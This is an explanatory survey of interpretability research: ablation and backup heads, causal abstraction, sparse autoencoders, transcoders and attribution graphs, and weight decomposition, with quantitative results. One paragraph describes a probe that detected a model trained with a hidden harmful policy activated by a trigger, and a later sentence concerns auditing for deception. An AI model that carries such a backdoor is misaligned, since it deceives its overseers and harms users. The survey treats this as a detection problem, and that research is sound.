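The simplest form of backup takes two components. A primary component outputs *p* = 1, a backup outputs ReLU(1 − *p*), and the total is their sum. Normally the backup outputs 0 and the total is 1. Removing the primary sets *p* to 0, so the backup outputs 1 and the total is still 1. Removing only the backup also leaves the total at 1. Both components therefore seem to do nothing when tested one at a time, but removing both reduces the total to 0.

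*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a real case in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model. Given "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". Three attention heads help supply the name. The right name normally scores 2.57 higher than the wrong one, and removing the three heads changes this margin by only 0.28, because eight backup heads compensate. Removing all eleven heads together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

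To find backup heads, Gong and colleagues measure the effect of removing each head, first from the intact model and then from the model without its primary heads, and rank the heads by how much the effect grows. A known backup ranked above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. When they removed other sets of three heads instead of the primary heads, choosing sets whose removal did similar damage, the figure fell to 40%, so the result depended on which heads were missing. The method requires researchers to know the primary heads in advance.

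In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that what looks like a backup switching on is usually a component that was opposing the removed one all along. Complete removal cannot distinguish these explanations, so they changed the strength of a signal in steps. They call its strength λ, which is 1 normally, 0 when the signal is absent and −1 when they replace it with the signal for the opposite answer. The contribution of a later component *r* roughly followed a straight line:

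*E*ᵣ(λ) = ownᵣ + γᵣλ

Here ownᵣ is the part of the contribution that does not depend on the signal, and γᵣ is the strength of the response to it. If ownᵣ is 1 and γᵣ is −3, the component contributes −2 normally and +1 once the signal is removed. It appears to compensate for the loss, but it follows the same rule throughout. If it switched on only when the signal was lost, its contribution would stay constant and then jump.

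Ahmad and colleagues tested 81 components in four models that judged whether statements were true. Of these, 68 had a reliable slope, and 52 of those 68 opposed the signal. Lines fitted to the responses at three strengths predicted the responses at intermediate strengths fairly well. The team chose components that promote or suppress words related to truth and falsity, so the proportions may differ for other components.

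The two explanations overlap, because the backup in the example above also responds in proportion to what is missing. Under either explanation, removing one component can greatly understate how much the intact network relies on it.

### Several explanations can fit one behaviour

Backups also make it unclear which circuit explains a behaviour. In the two-component example, the primary and the backup each produce the right output alone, so a search for the smallest circuit that reproduces the behaviour could return either one.

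A single circuit can fit several descriptions. In *Bucketing the Good Apples*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-2 small on input-output examples to compute "(*A* and *B*) or *C*". That formula is logically equivalent to "(*A* or *C*) and (*B* or *C*)", so we can't tell from the network's outputs, on any input, which of the two it follows.

Causal abstraction is a way to test such explanations. Researchers propose a simple causal model, match each of its variables to part of the network's activations, and swap that part between two inputs. If the explanation is right, the network's output should change exactly as the simple model predicts.

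One input has *A* and *B* true and *C* false, and a second has only *C* true. Both give the output "true". The test copies the activations that carry the intermediate result from the second input to the first. If they carry "*A* and *B*", the copied value is false and the output becomes false. If they carry "*A* or *C*", the copied value is true and the output stays true. Li and colleagues used swaps like these and found that the network followed the formula that uses "*A* and *B*".

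The test depends on how freely researchers can match variables to activations. According to Barez and colleagues, Sutter and colleagues found in 2025 that a sufficiently complex mapping can match a proposed causal model to any network, even one with random weights. Like an overly powerful probe, the mapping can do the computation itself. Distributed alignment search, a common method, limits this risk by only rotating the activation space and swapping a few of the resulting coordinates, so it may miss variables that the network encodes in a more complicated way.

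### Where simple explanations work

Despite these problems, researchers can read and steer many concepts along linear directions. In experiments by Lampinen and colleagues, adding or subtracting a single vector flipped a network's answer for one of two features on every test input without changing its answer for the other. Flipping the answer for the hard feature took a smaller vector, so that feature's low variance did not make it less important.

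Barez and colleagues also describe a linear probe that detected when a language model was about to follow a hidden harmful policy that its developers had trained it to follow only after a trigger. The probe distinguished these cases from ordinary ones almost perfectly, although the researchers had built its direction from simple yes-or-no prompts that contained neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour. The activations in the two cases were so far apart that many directions would probably have separated them. The probe is a useful detector, but it does not explain how the model produces the behaviour.

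Causal abstraction can also show which inputs an explanation works for, which can't be seen from a single average score. Li and colleagues connect two inputs if swapping activations between them in both directions gives the results the explanation predicts, and then look for groups in which almost every pair is connected. They applied this method to a model that read ten statements of the form "John fills a cup with beer" and then answered a question about one of them. The proposed explanation was that the model finds the answer by the statement's position in the list. This explanation worked well for the first three statements and the last, but poorly for the six in between.

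The next experiment used facts about cities in Llama-3.1-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters. The aim was to find a subspace that encoded a city's language but not its country, continent or time zone, so that swapping it would change only the language. A version of distributed alignment search designed to separate such attributes succeeded on only 14.3% of new cases. But the grouping method found sets of mostly English-speaking and mostly Spanish-speaking cities within which about 98% of swaps gave the predicted result.

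The 98% is weak evidence that the subspace controls the answer. Swapping the language between two English-speaking cities should leave the answer unchanged, so even a subspace with no effect on the output would pass. Swaps between cities with different languages test whether the subspace changes the answer, and these mostly failed. A deliberation module that tried to use this subspace to change a city's language from English to Spanish would therefore usually fail.

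## How well do sparse autoencoders separate the concepts in activations?

A probe can detect only a concept that someone has already thought of, and a single neuron may not correspond to any concept. Researchers developed sparse autoencoders to overcome both limits. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns, without labels, a large dictionary of directions in a layer's activation space, and rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few of these directions. If the layer holds features in superposition, the dictionary entries should ideally match those features.

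### How a sparse autoencoder works

The underlying method, sparse coding, is older than language models. Barez and colleagues trace it to the hypothesis that the brain represents an image with a few active signals out of many, which researchers explored in the 1990s by decomposing natural images. Given a vector *h*, the task is to find a dictionary *D*, whose columns are the entries, and a code *z* with few nonzero values, so that

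*h* ≈ *Dz*

The dictionary is overcomplete, which means that it has more entries than *h* has dimensions. Many different codes can then reproduce the same vector, and the demand for sparsity narrows the choice. Classical methods search for the best code for each vector separately, which is too slow for the activations of a modern language model. A sparse autoencoder instead uses an encoder to predict the code in one step, and a decoder to rebuild the activations from it:

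*z* = ReLU(*Wh* + *b*)

*ĥ* = *Dz* + *c*

Training adjusts *W*, *D* and the constants *b* and *c* to minimise the average, over a large body of text, of

*L* = ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² + λ Σ *z*ᵢ

The first term is the reconstruction error, the second is the sparsity penalty, and λ sets the balance between them. Counting the nonzero values would be a more direct penalty, but the count doesn't change when a value shrinks slightly, so gradient descent can't minimise it. The entries also have a fixed length of 1. Otherwise the autoencoder could double the length of every entry and halve every value in the code, which would halve the penalty without making the code sparser.

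In the triangle of three features in two dimensions, suppose the dictionary already contains the correct directions: (1, 0) for green, (−½, 0.87) for square and (−½, −0.87) for striped. The encoder reads them as before, the constants are zero and λ is 0.1. A green square has the activation vector (½, 0.87) and gets the code (½, ½, 0). The decoder adds half the green direction to half the square direction, which gives (0.25, 0.43), half the original vector. The squared error is 0.25 and the penalty is 0.1 × (½ + ½) = 0.1, so the loss is 0.35.

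The correct code, (1, 1, 0), would have no error and a penalty of 0.2, so training on this example increases the encoder's weights. But an object that is only green already gets the correct code of 1, and larger weights would make that code too large. No setting of this encoder gives the correct code for every feature on its own and every pair, so the trained weights are a compromise even though the dictionary is perfect.

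The penalty also shrinks the codes. For a green object, (1 − *z*)² + 0.1*z* is smallest at *z* = 0.95 instead of 1. Two popular variants avoid this shrinkage by limiting how many entries are active instead of how large they are. If the encoder produces 0.9, 0.3 and 0.1 before its activation function, a ReLU keeps all three. A Top-*k* autoencoder keeps the *k* largest, so with *k* = 2 it keeps 0.9 and 0.3 unchanged. A JumpReLU autoencoder learns a threshold for each entry and keeps any value above it, so with thresholds of 0.5 it keeps only 0.9. Top-*k* is easier to tune, but it allows the same number of entries for a simple input as for a complicated one.

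The learned entries have no names, so a language model usually reads the passages that activate each entry most strongly and proposes a description. A researcher can then test the description by steering, for example by fixing the entry at a high value, decoding, and checking whether the model's output moves towards the concept. This test matters because those passages can suggest a false meaning, as Bolukbasi and colleagues found with BERT's neurons.

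### From small models to Claude

In 2023, Anthropic and a separate group led by Hoagy Cunningham showed that sparse autoencoder features in small language models responded to single concepts more consistently than neurons did. It was unclear whether this would work in a large commercial model until May 2024, when Anthropic's *Scaling Monosemanticity* reported extracting up to 34 million features from Claude 3 Sonnet. Some features responded to the same concept in several languages and in images, and researchers could use them to steer the model. OpenAI researchers trained Top-*k* autoencoders on GPT-4, and Google DeepMind released trained autoencoders for its open Gemma models. Many later studies use these Gemma autoencoders.

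These results showed that large models contain many directions that people can interpret and use, but not that a dictionary is complete or that its entries are the units the model computes with.

### Transcoders and attribution graphs

An autoencoder describes what a layer contains but not how the network computed it. A transcoder has the same structure but predicts an MLP layer's output from that layer's input. Its entries can therefore stand in for the layer's neurons, and researchers can trace how one entry contributes to another.

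*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) extended this to cross-layer transcoders, in which each entry reads from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. A feature that matters in ten layers then needs only one entry, which makes the circuits much simpler. The Anthropic team trained versions with up to 10 million entries for an 18-layer research model and up to 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

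They then replaced the MLP layers of the 18-layer model with the largest transcoder. The modified model's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. The test was harder than predicting ordinary text, because they kept only prompts that the original model got right with less than 80% confidence. Errors also built up, since each layer received the imperfect output of the layers before it.

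To study a single prompt, they removed this mismatch by fixing the attention patterns and normalisation factors at their values from the original run and adding whatever each layer's reconstruction had missed. The replacement then gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt, but only because of these corrections, so the match is not evidence that the two models work in the same way.

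With attention fixed, the direct effect of one entry on another is linear. An entry with activity 3 and a connection of weight 0.5 contributes 1.5 to the next entry. The sum of all such contributions is the next entry's activity before its threshold. An attribution graph draws the entries as nodes and the contributions as arrows. It also has error nodes for the parts that each reconstruction misses, but it does not show where these errors come from.

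In one example, the model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". In the graph, separate paths run from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" through entries for saying each word's first letter, and meet at an entry for saying "DAG". "National" has little influence. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it mainly affects where the model directs its attention, which the graph treats as given. When they changed the activity of entries in the real model, the effects agreed with the graphs, with some exceptions.

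The full graph for even a short prompt can have millions of arrows. Pruning typically cuts the number of nodes tenfold while losing 20% of the behaviour the graph explained, but hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of arrows can remain. A third-party summary, Knowledge Atlas' *Circuit Tracing*, reports that only about 25% of prompts yield a satisfying insight. So the 50% agreement on next tokens overstates how often a person can use a graph to understand what the model did.

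When Anthropic released its software in May 2025, its *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) described the graphs as only "(partially)" revealing a model's steps. According to Neuronpedia, a website for exploring dictionary entries and graphs, researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind have since replicated and extended the method.

### Entries that are too narrow

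Researchers choose the number of entries in an autoencoder's dictionary, and this number affects which concepts appear. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (Greenspan, Berman and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a "scientist" entry that splits, in a larger dictionary, into entries for Einstein, Turing and Goeppert-Mayer. Splitting can be helpful, as when an entry for "bank" divides into investment banks and river banks. But a deliberation module with a rule about scientists would have to collect all the narrower entries, and would miss any scientist without one. Such splitting looks like fracture in the network, although the autoencoder may have caused it. Matryoshka autoencoders partly address splitting by nesting small dictionaries inside larger ones and requiring the small ones to work alone too.

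In feature absorption, a general entry remains but fails to activate on some inputs it should cover. Barez and colleagues describe an entry for words starting with S that does not activate on "short", because an entry for "short" has absorbed part of the general entry's direction.

The sparsity penalty encourages an autoencoder to fold a general concept into the entry for a specific word. Suppose "starts with S" and "is the word *short*" are perpendicular directions, each with strength 1. Representing them with two separate entries takes activations that sum to 2. A single entry pointing halfway between them reproduces the same vector with an activation of 1.41, so the penalty is lower and the reconstruction is equally good. But the "starts with S" entry is then inactive for "short", and anyone who relies on it gets the wrong answer for that word. The entry still works for most other words,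 so a casual check would probably miss the problem, though comparing the entry with a probe for the same concept can reveal it.

### Dead entries and disagreement between runs

A dead entry never or almost never activates. If an entry's initial direction gives a negative sum for every input, the ReLU always outputs zero, so the entry receives no gradient to move it towards a more useful direction. In a poorly tuned autoencoder, 10% to 50% of the dictionary can be dead. Dead entries waste capacity but do not mislead anyone, and researchers can restart them using inputs that the autoencoder reconstructs badly.

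Differences between training runs are a more serious problem. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained autoencoders on the same activations from Llama-3-8B with different random starting weights, and only 30% of the entries had a match in the other run. Frequent and clear concepts tend to recur across runs more than rarer ones do.

In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) found that the most important entries were less stable between runs than other entries in several models. They measured an entry's importance by how much the model's predictions worsened without it, and counted two entries as a match if their directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. In GPT-2, an average of 47 of the 50 most important entries had no match in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 entries chosen at random.

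They traced this to massive activations, extremely large values in a few dimensions at certain tokens. In the middle layers they studied, these put 70% to 99.9% of the variance along a single direction. An autoencoder can reproduce a signal along that direction in many ways. To produce (10, 0, 0), it can use the entry (1, 0, 0) with a code of 10, or the entries (0.8, 0.6, 0) and (0.8, −0.6, 0) with codes of 6.25 each, so that the unwanted parts cancel. Another run might use (0.8, 0, 0.6) and (0.8, 0, −0.6). All three solutions are exact, but the similarity between entries from the two pairs is only 0.64, so they do not count as a match.

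The example also shows why such entries seem important. Removing one of the first pair leaves (5, −3.75, 0), where the −3.75 was not in the original activation. In four models, Delisle and Tan removed only the part of each important entry that lay outside the dominant direction. This reproduced 88% to 100% of the damage, so most of the measured importance came from upsetting the cancellation.

A penalty on the size of the codes favours the single entry, because its code is 10 while the others add up to 12.5. When Delisle and Tan added such a penalty to a Top-*k* autoencoder for GPT-2, the share of important entries that matched between runs rose from 6.4% to 94.9%, with almost no change in sparsity or reconstruction. The penalty that causes shrinkage thus makes the dictionary more reproducible. When they instead removed the dominant direction before training and added it back afterwards,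 the match rate rose to between 73% and 99.5% in the affected models. Across whole dictionaries, however, the rate stayed between 44% and 68%. Massive activations explain why the top-ranked entries were so unstable, but not why so many ordinary entries differ between runs.

### What a good reconstruction score can hide

Massive activations also inflate the usual measure of reconstruction quality, the share of variance explained. If a share *w* of the variance lies along the dominant direction, and the autoencoder reproduces that direction almost perfectly, the unexplained share of the total is approximately

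(1 − *w*) × *u*

where *u* is the unexplained share of everything else. For Qwen-2.5-7B, *w* was about 0.9989 and *u* was 0.33, so the product was about 0.0004. The autoencoder explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed a third of the variance outside one direction, which is where most concepts would be. This was the most extreme case, but the standard autoencoders that Delisle and Tan trained left 12% to 33% of this remaining variance unexplained.

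The part of the activations that autoencoders miss also seems to affect the model's predictions. In 2024, Wes Gurnee replaced a model's activations with an autoencoder's reconstructions and found that its predictions changed 2 to 4.5 times as much as they did after a random error of the same size. *Feature Integration Spaces* (Claflin, 2026) found a factor of about 3 in another model. A random error would have less effect because it would mostly fall in directions that the model hardly uses.

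### Labels that look right

Even an entry with a convincing label may not represent the whole concept. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) examined an entry for mentions of living rooms in Gemma-2-9B. It scored the entry by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen example with the concept gets a higher value than one without it, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The entry scored 0.99 on English sentences but only 0.64 on French translations. The French phrase for "living room" did not activate it at all, so its label should have specified English. Another entry was described as "names of researchers and scientific authors" but identified Italian topics with an AUC of 0.989.

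*Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) reports that autoencoders can find interpretable entries even in a network that has learned nothing. A transformer with random weights still gives every occurrence of "Paris" the same initial vector, so later activations can retain a recognisable trace of the word. An autoencoder may find this trace, and the passages that activate the entry will all mention Paris. The entry then reflects a real pattern in the text, which the model did not have to learn. To show that an entry reflects what a model learned, researchers need to compare it with entries from an untrained copy or test its effect on the model's behaviour.

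### Comparisons with simpler methods

A dictionary that contains a model's real concepts should help with practical tasks. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 500 concepts on two layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. The concepts came from the labels of existing autoencoder entries, which should have favoured autoencoders. A language model wrote 144 training examples per concept for the methods that needed them.

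For detection, each method had to identify new passages that contained the concept. For steering, it had to make the model include the concept in its answers to unrelated instructions. A language model gave each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The score was the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a 0 on any of them made the score 0.

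| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference between average activations with and without the concept | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Autoencoder, entry chosen with training examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | – |
| Autoencoder, entry chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| LoRA, which trains a small addition to the weights | – | 0.615 |

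Using training examples to choose the autoencoder's entries raised its detection score from 0.695 to 0.917, so much of the original weakness lay in the labels. The detection test was also somewhat easy, since counting words scored 0.914. For steering, the entries chosen with training examples did slightly worse than the original ones. The linear probe was among the best detectors but steered worse than the autoencoder. A direction that a deliberation module can use to read a concept may therefore work poorly for writing that concept back into the activations.

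Kantamneni and colleagues collected 113 yes-or-no classification tasks from existing data. One task was to predict whether a headline appeared on a front page. They trained classifiers on activations from Gemma-2-9B, with five standard methods, including logistic regression, as baselines. The autoencoder version ran logistic regression on up to 128 dictionary entries, chosen for how much they differed between the two classes.

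Reporting the best test result from many methods will sometimes favour one by luck. To avoid this, the researchers used separate validation data to pick the best method for each task, once with autoencoders among the options and once without, and only then measured performance on the test data. With plenty of training data, they picked an autoencoder for 14 of the 113 tasks, but adding autoencoders to the options slightly lowered average performance. Autoencoders did not help on average with few examples, unbalanced classes or mislabelled data either, and they often generalised worse when the test inputs changed, for instance to another language.

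An earlier Anthropic study had found a small advantage for autoencoders, and Kantamneni and colleagues tried to work out why. When their autoencoder classifiers and the baselines both used only the last token of each text, the autoencoder classifiers won on 2.2% of datasets. This rose to 19.6% when the autoencoder classifiers used each entry's highest value across all tokens, as Anthropic had done, while the baselines still used only the last token. It fell to 8.7% once the baselines could also use the whole text.

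Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue in *Steering LLMs?* that AxBench treated autoencoders unfairly. They labelled entries by matching them with the tags that users had attached to posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, and tuned the steering strength separately for each entry. On topics from several of these sites, autoencoders steered Gemma-2-9B about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, but not as well as prompting.

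This shows that better labels and tuning can make autoencoder steering much more effective. The comparison with LoRA is less reliable because Jørgensen and Hansen kept at most the 50 best matches between entries and tags for each site, whereas the LoRA score came from the original AxBench concepts. Prompting also did better with the new labels, so LoRA might have too. Jørgensen and Hansen recommend steering more for research than for products because they regard it as "controlled damage" to the model.

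### Is discovery a different job?

Defenders of autoencoders reply that these benchmarks test autoencoders on the wrong task. A probe needs labelled examples of a concept, so someone must already know what to look for. An autoencoder produces a list of candidates that may include concepts nobody expected. Barez and colleagues likewise say autoencoders were designed for exploration, and recommend probes and other supervised methods when the concept is already known. Wu and colleagues also see the approaches as complementary.

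Work by Kantamneni and colleagues offers some support for this reply. When the task was to distinguish human writing from ChatGPT's, one of the most useful autoencoder entries responded mainly to punctuation. This led them to discover a flaw in the data. The ChatGPT texts more often ended with a full stop, and the human texts with a space. Another entry led them to suspect that many sentences in a well-known grammar dataset were mislabelled. Ordinary logistic regression could also reveal both problems, but they found them first through the autoencoder.

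A fair test of discovery would give two teams the same model but only one team a dictionary, then count how many unexpected concepts each team finds and confirms by intervention. The classification benchmarks do not do this, so they leave the defenders' claim mostly untested. An entry that appears in only one training run can still be a useful lead if steering confirms it, but a missing entry proves little, because the concept may be split, absorbed or part of the unexplained error. For example, an auditor who found no entry for deception could not conclude that the model does not represent it.

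### Do dictionaries miss interactions?

Claflin proposes that part of the missing information concerns how features combine. For example, "surprise" suggests joy when paired with "birthday" but anxiety when paired with "diagnosis". A standard decoder adds the dictionary entries for the two words, so it can represent an effect that depends on the pair only if the dictionary has a separate entry for the combination. On this view, some polysemantic neurons compute a relationship between concepts rather than storing unrelated concepts in the same place.

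To capture these relationships, Claflin gave an autoencoder with 50,000 entries two additional components. One makes further linear combinations of the active entries. The other multiplies entries in pairs. For two entries with activities *f*₁ and *f*₂ and learned weights *v*₁ and *v*₂, it calculates

½[(*v*₁*f*₁ + *v*₂*f*₂)² − (*v*₁*f*₁)² − (*v*₂*f*₂)²] = *v*₁*v*₂*f*₁*f*₂

which is zero unless both entries are active. The formula extends to thousands of entries without listing every pair. When Claflin trained all the components together on one layer of OpenLLaMA-3B, the reconstruction error fell from 0.275 to 0.162, a reduction of 41.3%.

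Most of this gain probably has little to do with interactions. In an earlier version that added the components to a finished autoencoder, the linear component supplied 95.5% of the correction. In the joint version, the linear component alone reduced the distortion of the model's predictions by 50.9%, and adding the pairwise component raised the reduction only to 51.9%. A linear combination of entries cannot express that "surprise" means something different next to "birthday", so the linear component's improvement suggests instead that the original autoencoder used its entries poorly.

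The best evidence for real interactions comes from an intervention. Claflin used a second autoencoder to break the pairwise component into 7,500 features, then changed the one that responded most strongly to combinations of formality and emotion. The effect on formal and informal words depended on whether they were emotional (*p* = 0.027). Selecting one feature from thousands weakens this evidence, although a comparison feature showed no such effect. The interaction features were also hard to interpret, because the inputs that most activated them were often just "that" or a closing bracket. Claflin's idea is plausible, since networks clearly compute with combinations of concepts, but the experiment covers one layer of one model and finds only a small nonlinear part.

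### The method in late 2026

Sparse autoencoders remain a standard tool for exploring activations, but researchers now expect less of them. In a November 2026 survey, Barez and colleagues advise treating a dictionary as one workable approximation rather than a list of a model's true features. They also recommend reporting dead entries, duplicates and agreement between runs alongside reconstruction error, and checking whether an entry's effect on the model matches its label. Newer designs reconstruct activations better but are not reliably more useful. Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight designs from 2023 and 2024 and found no statistically significant improvement in classification. Some researchers now split a network's weights instead of its activations, and others train language models to describe activations in words.

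When a designer connects a deliberation module to a network, a dictionary is most useful early on, for finding out which variables the network might represent. Once the designer has chosen a variable such as "green", a probe trained on labelled examples will usually read it more reliably than a dictionary entry will.

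## Can a network's weights be split into separate mechanisms?

A probe or a dictionary entry can show that a layer represents "green", but not how the network uses that information. In the earlier example of green squares and red circles, a network could rely on colour, shape or both, and the activations on its training images fit all three rules. Its weights on the two features show which rule it follows, so we can use them to predict its output for a green circle without testing one.

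Transcoders are meant to describe a layer's computation, but they can reproduce its recorded behaviour using a different rule from the one the layer uses. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) argue that this makes it hard to know which weights to edit, or how the network will behave on other kinds of text. Their method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), splits the weights themselves. The interpretability company Goodfire published it in May 2026.

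### Subcomponents and their importance

There are infinitely many ways to write a matrix as a sum of other matrices, so the method needs conditions that favour some over others. VPD first requires each part to be very simple. It writes each weight matrix as

*W* = Σ *u*ᵢ*v*ᵢᵀ + Δ

Each term *u*ᵢ*v*ᵢᵀ is a rank-one matrix called a subcomponent. Given the activations *h*, it outputs (*v*ᵢ · *h*)*u*ᵢ, so *v*ᵢ is the direction it reads and *u*ᵢ is the direction it writes. For example, with *v* = (1, 0) and *u* = (0, 2), it reads the first activation and adds twice that value to the second output. A matrix can have more subcomponents than rows or columns, so they can act on features in superposition. Δ is the remainder, which training keeps small.

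The method also assumes that a network uses only a few of its mechanisms at a time. Goodfire's *Paper Summary* gives the example of a model whose weights store the fact that Paris is the capital of France. If a prompt doesn't need this fact, removing it from the weights should not change the model's output.

A second network, trained alongside the decomposition, estimates each subcomponent's causal importance *g* at each token, on a scale from 0 to 1. A value of 1 means the subcomponent must stay, and 0 means removing any part of it doesn't change the model's output.

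### Removal in any combination

To test these estimates, VPD runs the model with masked weights:

*W*′ = Σ *m*ᵢ*u*ᵢ*v*ᵢᵀ, where *m*ᵢ = *g*ᵢ + (1 − *g*ᵢ)*r*ᵢ

Each *r*ᵢ can be any number from 0 to 1, so the mask *m*ᵢ can take any value from *g*ᵢ to 1. If *g*ᵢ is 1, the mask is always 1, and if *g*ᵢ is 0, it can be anything from 0 to 1. Δ has its own mask and always counts as unimportant. The importances and the masked weights differ from token to token. Ideally, the model's output stays almost the same for every choice of the *r*ᵢ.

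This is much stricter than removing all the unimportant subcomponents at once. Suppose the rest of a network gives the word "her" a score of 5, and subcomponents A and B add 3 and −3.

| Removed | Score for "her" |
|---|---|
| Neither | 5 |
| Both | 5 |
| Only A | 2 |
| Only B | 8 |

A test that only removed both together would make them look unimportant. But if both had an importance of 0, the score would be 5 + 3*r*_A − 3*r*_B, which ranges from 2 to 8. So VPD should mark both as important.

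The strict rule also excludes decompositions that are just lookup tables. Such a decomposition could have a separate subcomponent for every training example, built to give the right output there and marked as important only there. Keeping only the important subcomponents would then reproduce the training outputs perfectly but reveal nothing about the network. If ten of these subcomponents each output 1 on the same input, the one marked as important gives the correct total of 1, but switching on the other nine raises the total to 10.

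Backup components are still a problem. In the earlier example, the outputs of the primary component and its backup normally add up to 1. If we mark only the primary as important, the total stays at 1 however much of the backup we remove. The same is true if we mark only the backup, because it makes up for whatever the primary loses. Both labellings therefore pass the test, and a method that minimises the number of important parts will drop one of the two components. In *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026) warn that redundant mechanisms could be missed this way and that no version of parameter decomposition has yet dealt with the problem.

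### Random and adversarial removals

Nobody can test every combination, so VPD draws some of the *r*ᵢ at random and chooses others by gradient ascent to make the output as wrong as possible. It measures the error by the KL divergence between the original and masked models' next-token predictions, which is 0 if their probabilities are identical.

Random sampling can miss large errors. Suppose 100 supposedly unimportant subcomponents affect a score, half by +0.1 and half by −0.1, so that their total effect is zero. Random masks typically move the score by about 0.3, because the errors mostly cancel. An adversary that removes every negative contribution and keeps every positive one moves it by 5.

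The same case shows why requiring complete robustness would be too strict. When features are in superposition, unused circuits add small amounts of interference that normally cancel. An adversary that could tune its removals to each input could turn this interference into a large error, and so rule out a good decomposition. When Bushnaq and colleagues evaluate a decomposition, they therefore make the adversary use the same *r*ᵢ for every text in a batch, so that it has to find flaws that affect many inputs. They have no principled way to decide how much robustness is enough.

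### Fewer and simpler parts

Marking every subcomponent as important would pass all these tests, so VPD penalises importance. The minimality penalty is the sum of *g*^*p* over all subcomponents, averaged over tokens. The exponent *p* falls from 2 to 0.4 during training. An importance of 0.1 adds only 0.01 to the penalty at first but about 0.4 at the end, so the penalty gradually approaches a count of the subcomponents in use.

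Even a rank-one subcomponent can combine two unrelated jobs. Suppose one does a job on 500 tokens and a different job on 500 others. Splitting it in two doesn't reduce the minimality penalty, which is 1,000 either way before averaging. VPD therefore adds a frequency penalty of

*s* log₂(1 + *s*)

where *s* is the subcomponent's total importance over a batch, with each value again raised to the power *p*. The combined subcomponent costs about 9,970 and the two separate ones about 8,970 together, so splitting now pays. Bushnaq and colleagues chose this formula largely by trial and error, and they acknowledge that there is no general measure of how simple a subcomponent is.

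### What changed from earlier versions

VPD is the third version of the method. Attribution-based parameter decomposition, from early 2025, introduced the idea of splitting a network into parts that sum to the original weights, with each input using only a few parts. Each part was as large as the whole network, so memory requirements limited the method to toy models. Stochastic parameter decomposition, later that year, replaced these parts with rank-one subcomponents and added the learned importances and random removals. When its developers tried it on language models, an adversary could find removals of "unimportant" subcomponents that made the predictions worse than random guesses. VPD added the adversarial removals and the frequency penalty, and was the first version to decompose a whole language model.

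### How well it reproduces a small language model

That model has four layers and 67 million parameters, 28 million of them outside the embeddings. Bushnaq and colleagues trained it on the Pile, a large collection of English text and code, and started VPD with 38,912 subcomponents for the model's 24 weight matrices. Only 9,972 remained in use, and the model needed an average of 205 of them per token.

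The next table shows the prediction error without Δ. The last column gives the share of the original training after which the model had the same error.

| Subcomponents used | Prediction error | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Important ones, with the rest randomly masked | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only those with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
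| Only those with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

Together, the subcomponents almost reproduce the original weights. Using only the ones selected for each token loses much more. Still, 11.8% is better than it looks, because language models improve quickly at the start of training and slowly afterwards. An earlier study that replaced a single layer of GPT-4 with an autoencoder reported 10%, but the two models differ so much that the figures are only loosely comparable.

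The adversarial test is more worrying. An adversary given 20 steps to search for harmful removals raised the KL divergence to 0.83. The divergence reached 3.8 with 80 steps and 40.2 with 320. Removing some combinations of supposedly unimportant subcomponents therefore severely damages the model's predictions, and the decomposition meets its own criterion only against a fairly weak adversary.

Bushnaq and colleagues also compared VPD with transcoders by replacing all four MLP layers at once. VPD raised the prediction error less than the transcoders did for a given number of active parts, whether they counted parts per matrix, parts per layer or active parameters. But this test favours VPD, because they had trained VPD to match the model's final output and the transcoders to match each layer's output.

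Training the transcoders on the final output as well removed VPD's overall lead. When every transcoder received the original model's activations, the best ones raised the error by only 0.18, compared with about 0.3 to 0.4 for VPD. The same kind of transcoder raised the error by 2.9 to 3.5 when each one received the imperfect outputs of those before it, while VPD's error hardly changed between the two tests. This is good evidence that VPD stays closer to what each layer does, since a faithful copy of a layer should work in both settings.

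### Are the subcomponents meaningful and stable?

To measure interpretability, Bushnaq and colleagues showed a language model several passages on which a subcomponent was important and one on which it was not, and asked it to find the odd one out. Guessing would succeed 20% of the time. The model did about as well with subcomponents as with ordinary transcoder entries, but only if the researchers ignored importances below 0.1. This cutoff is reasonable because removing subcomponents below it barely affects the predictions of the model they come from.

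VPD also seems to avoid feature splitting. When Bushnaq and colleagues varied the number of available subcomponents from half to four times the original, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. With transcoders, the number in use grew roughly in proportion to dictionary size.

They also looked for entries in a small dictionary that had several close matches in a larger one. They found this for 57% of entries in one kind of transcoder but only 2.7% of VPD's subcomponents. This second comparison is less convincing because VPD's subcomponents often have no close match in another run. Between runs with different random starting weights, the best matches for whole subcomponents had an average cosine similarity of 0.28. The subcomponents' read and write directions, compared separately, averaged about 0.5. The output directions of transcoders trained in the usual way reached 0.81 or 0.61,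 depending on the type.

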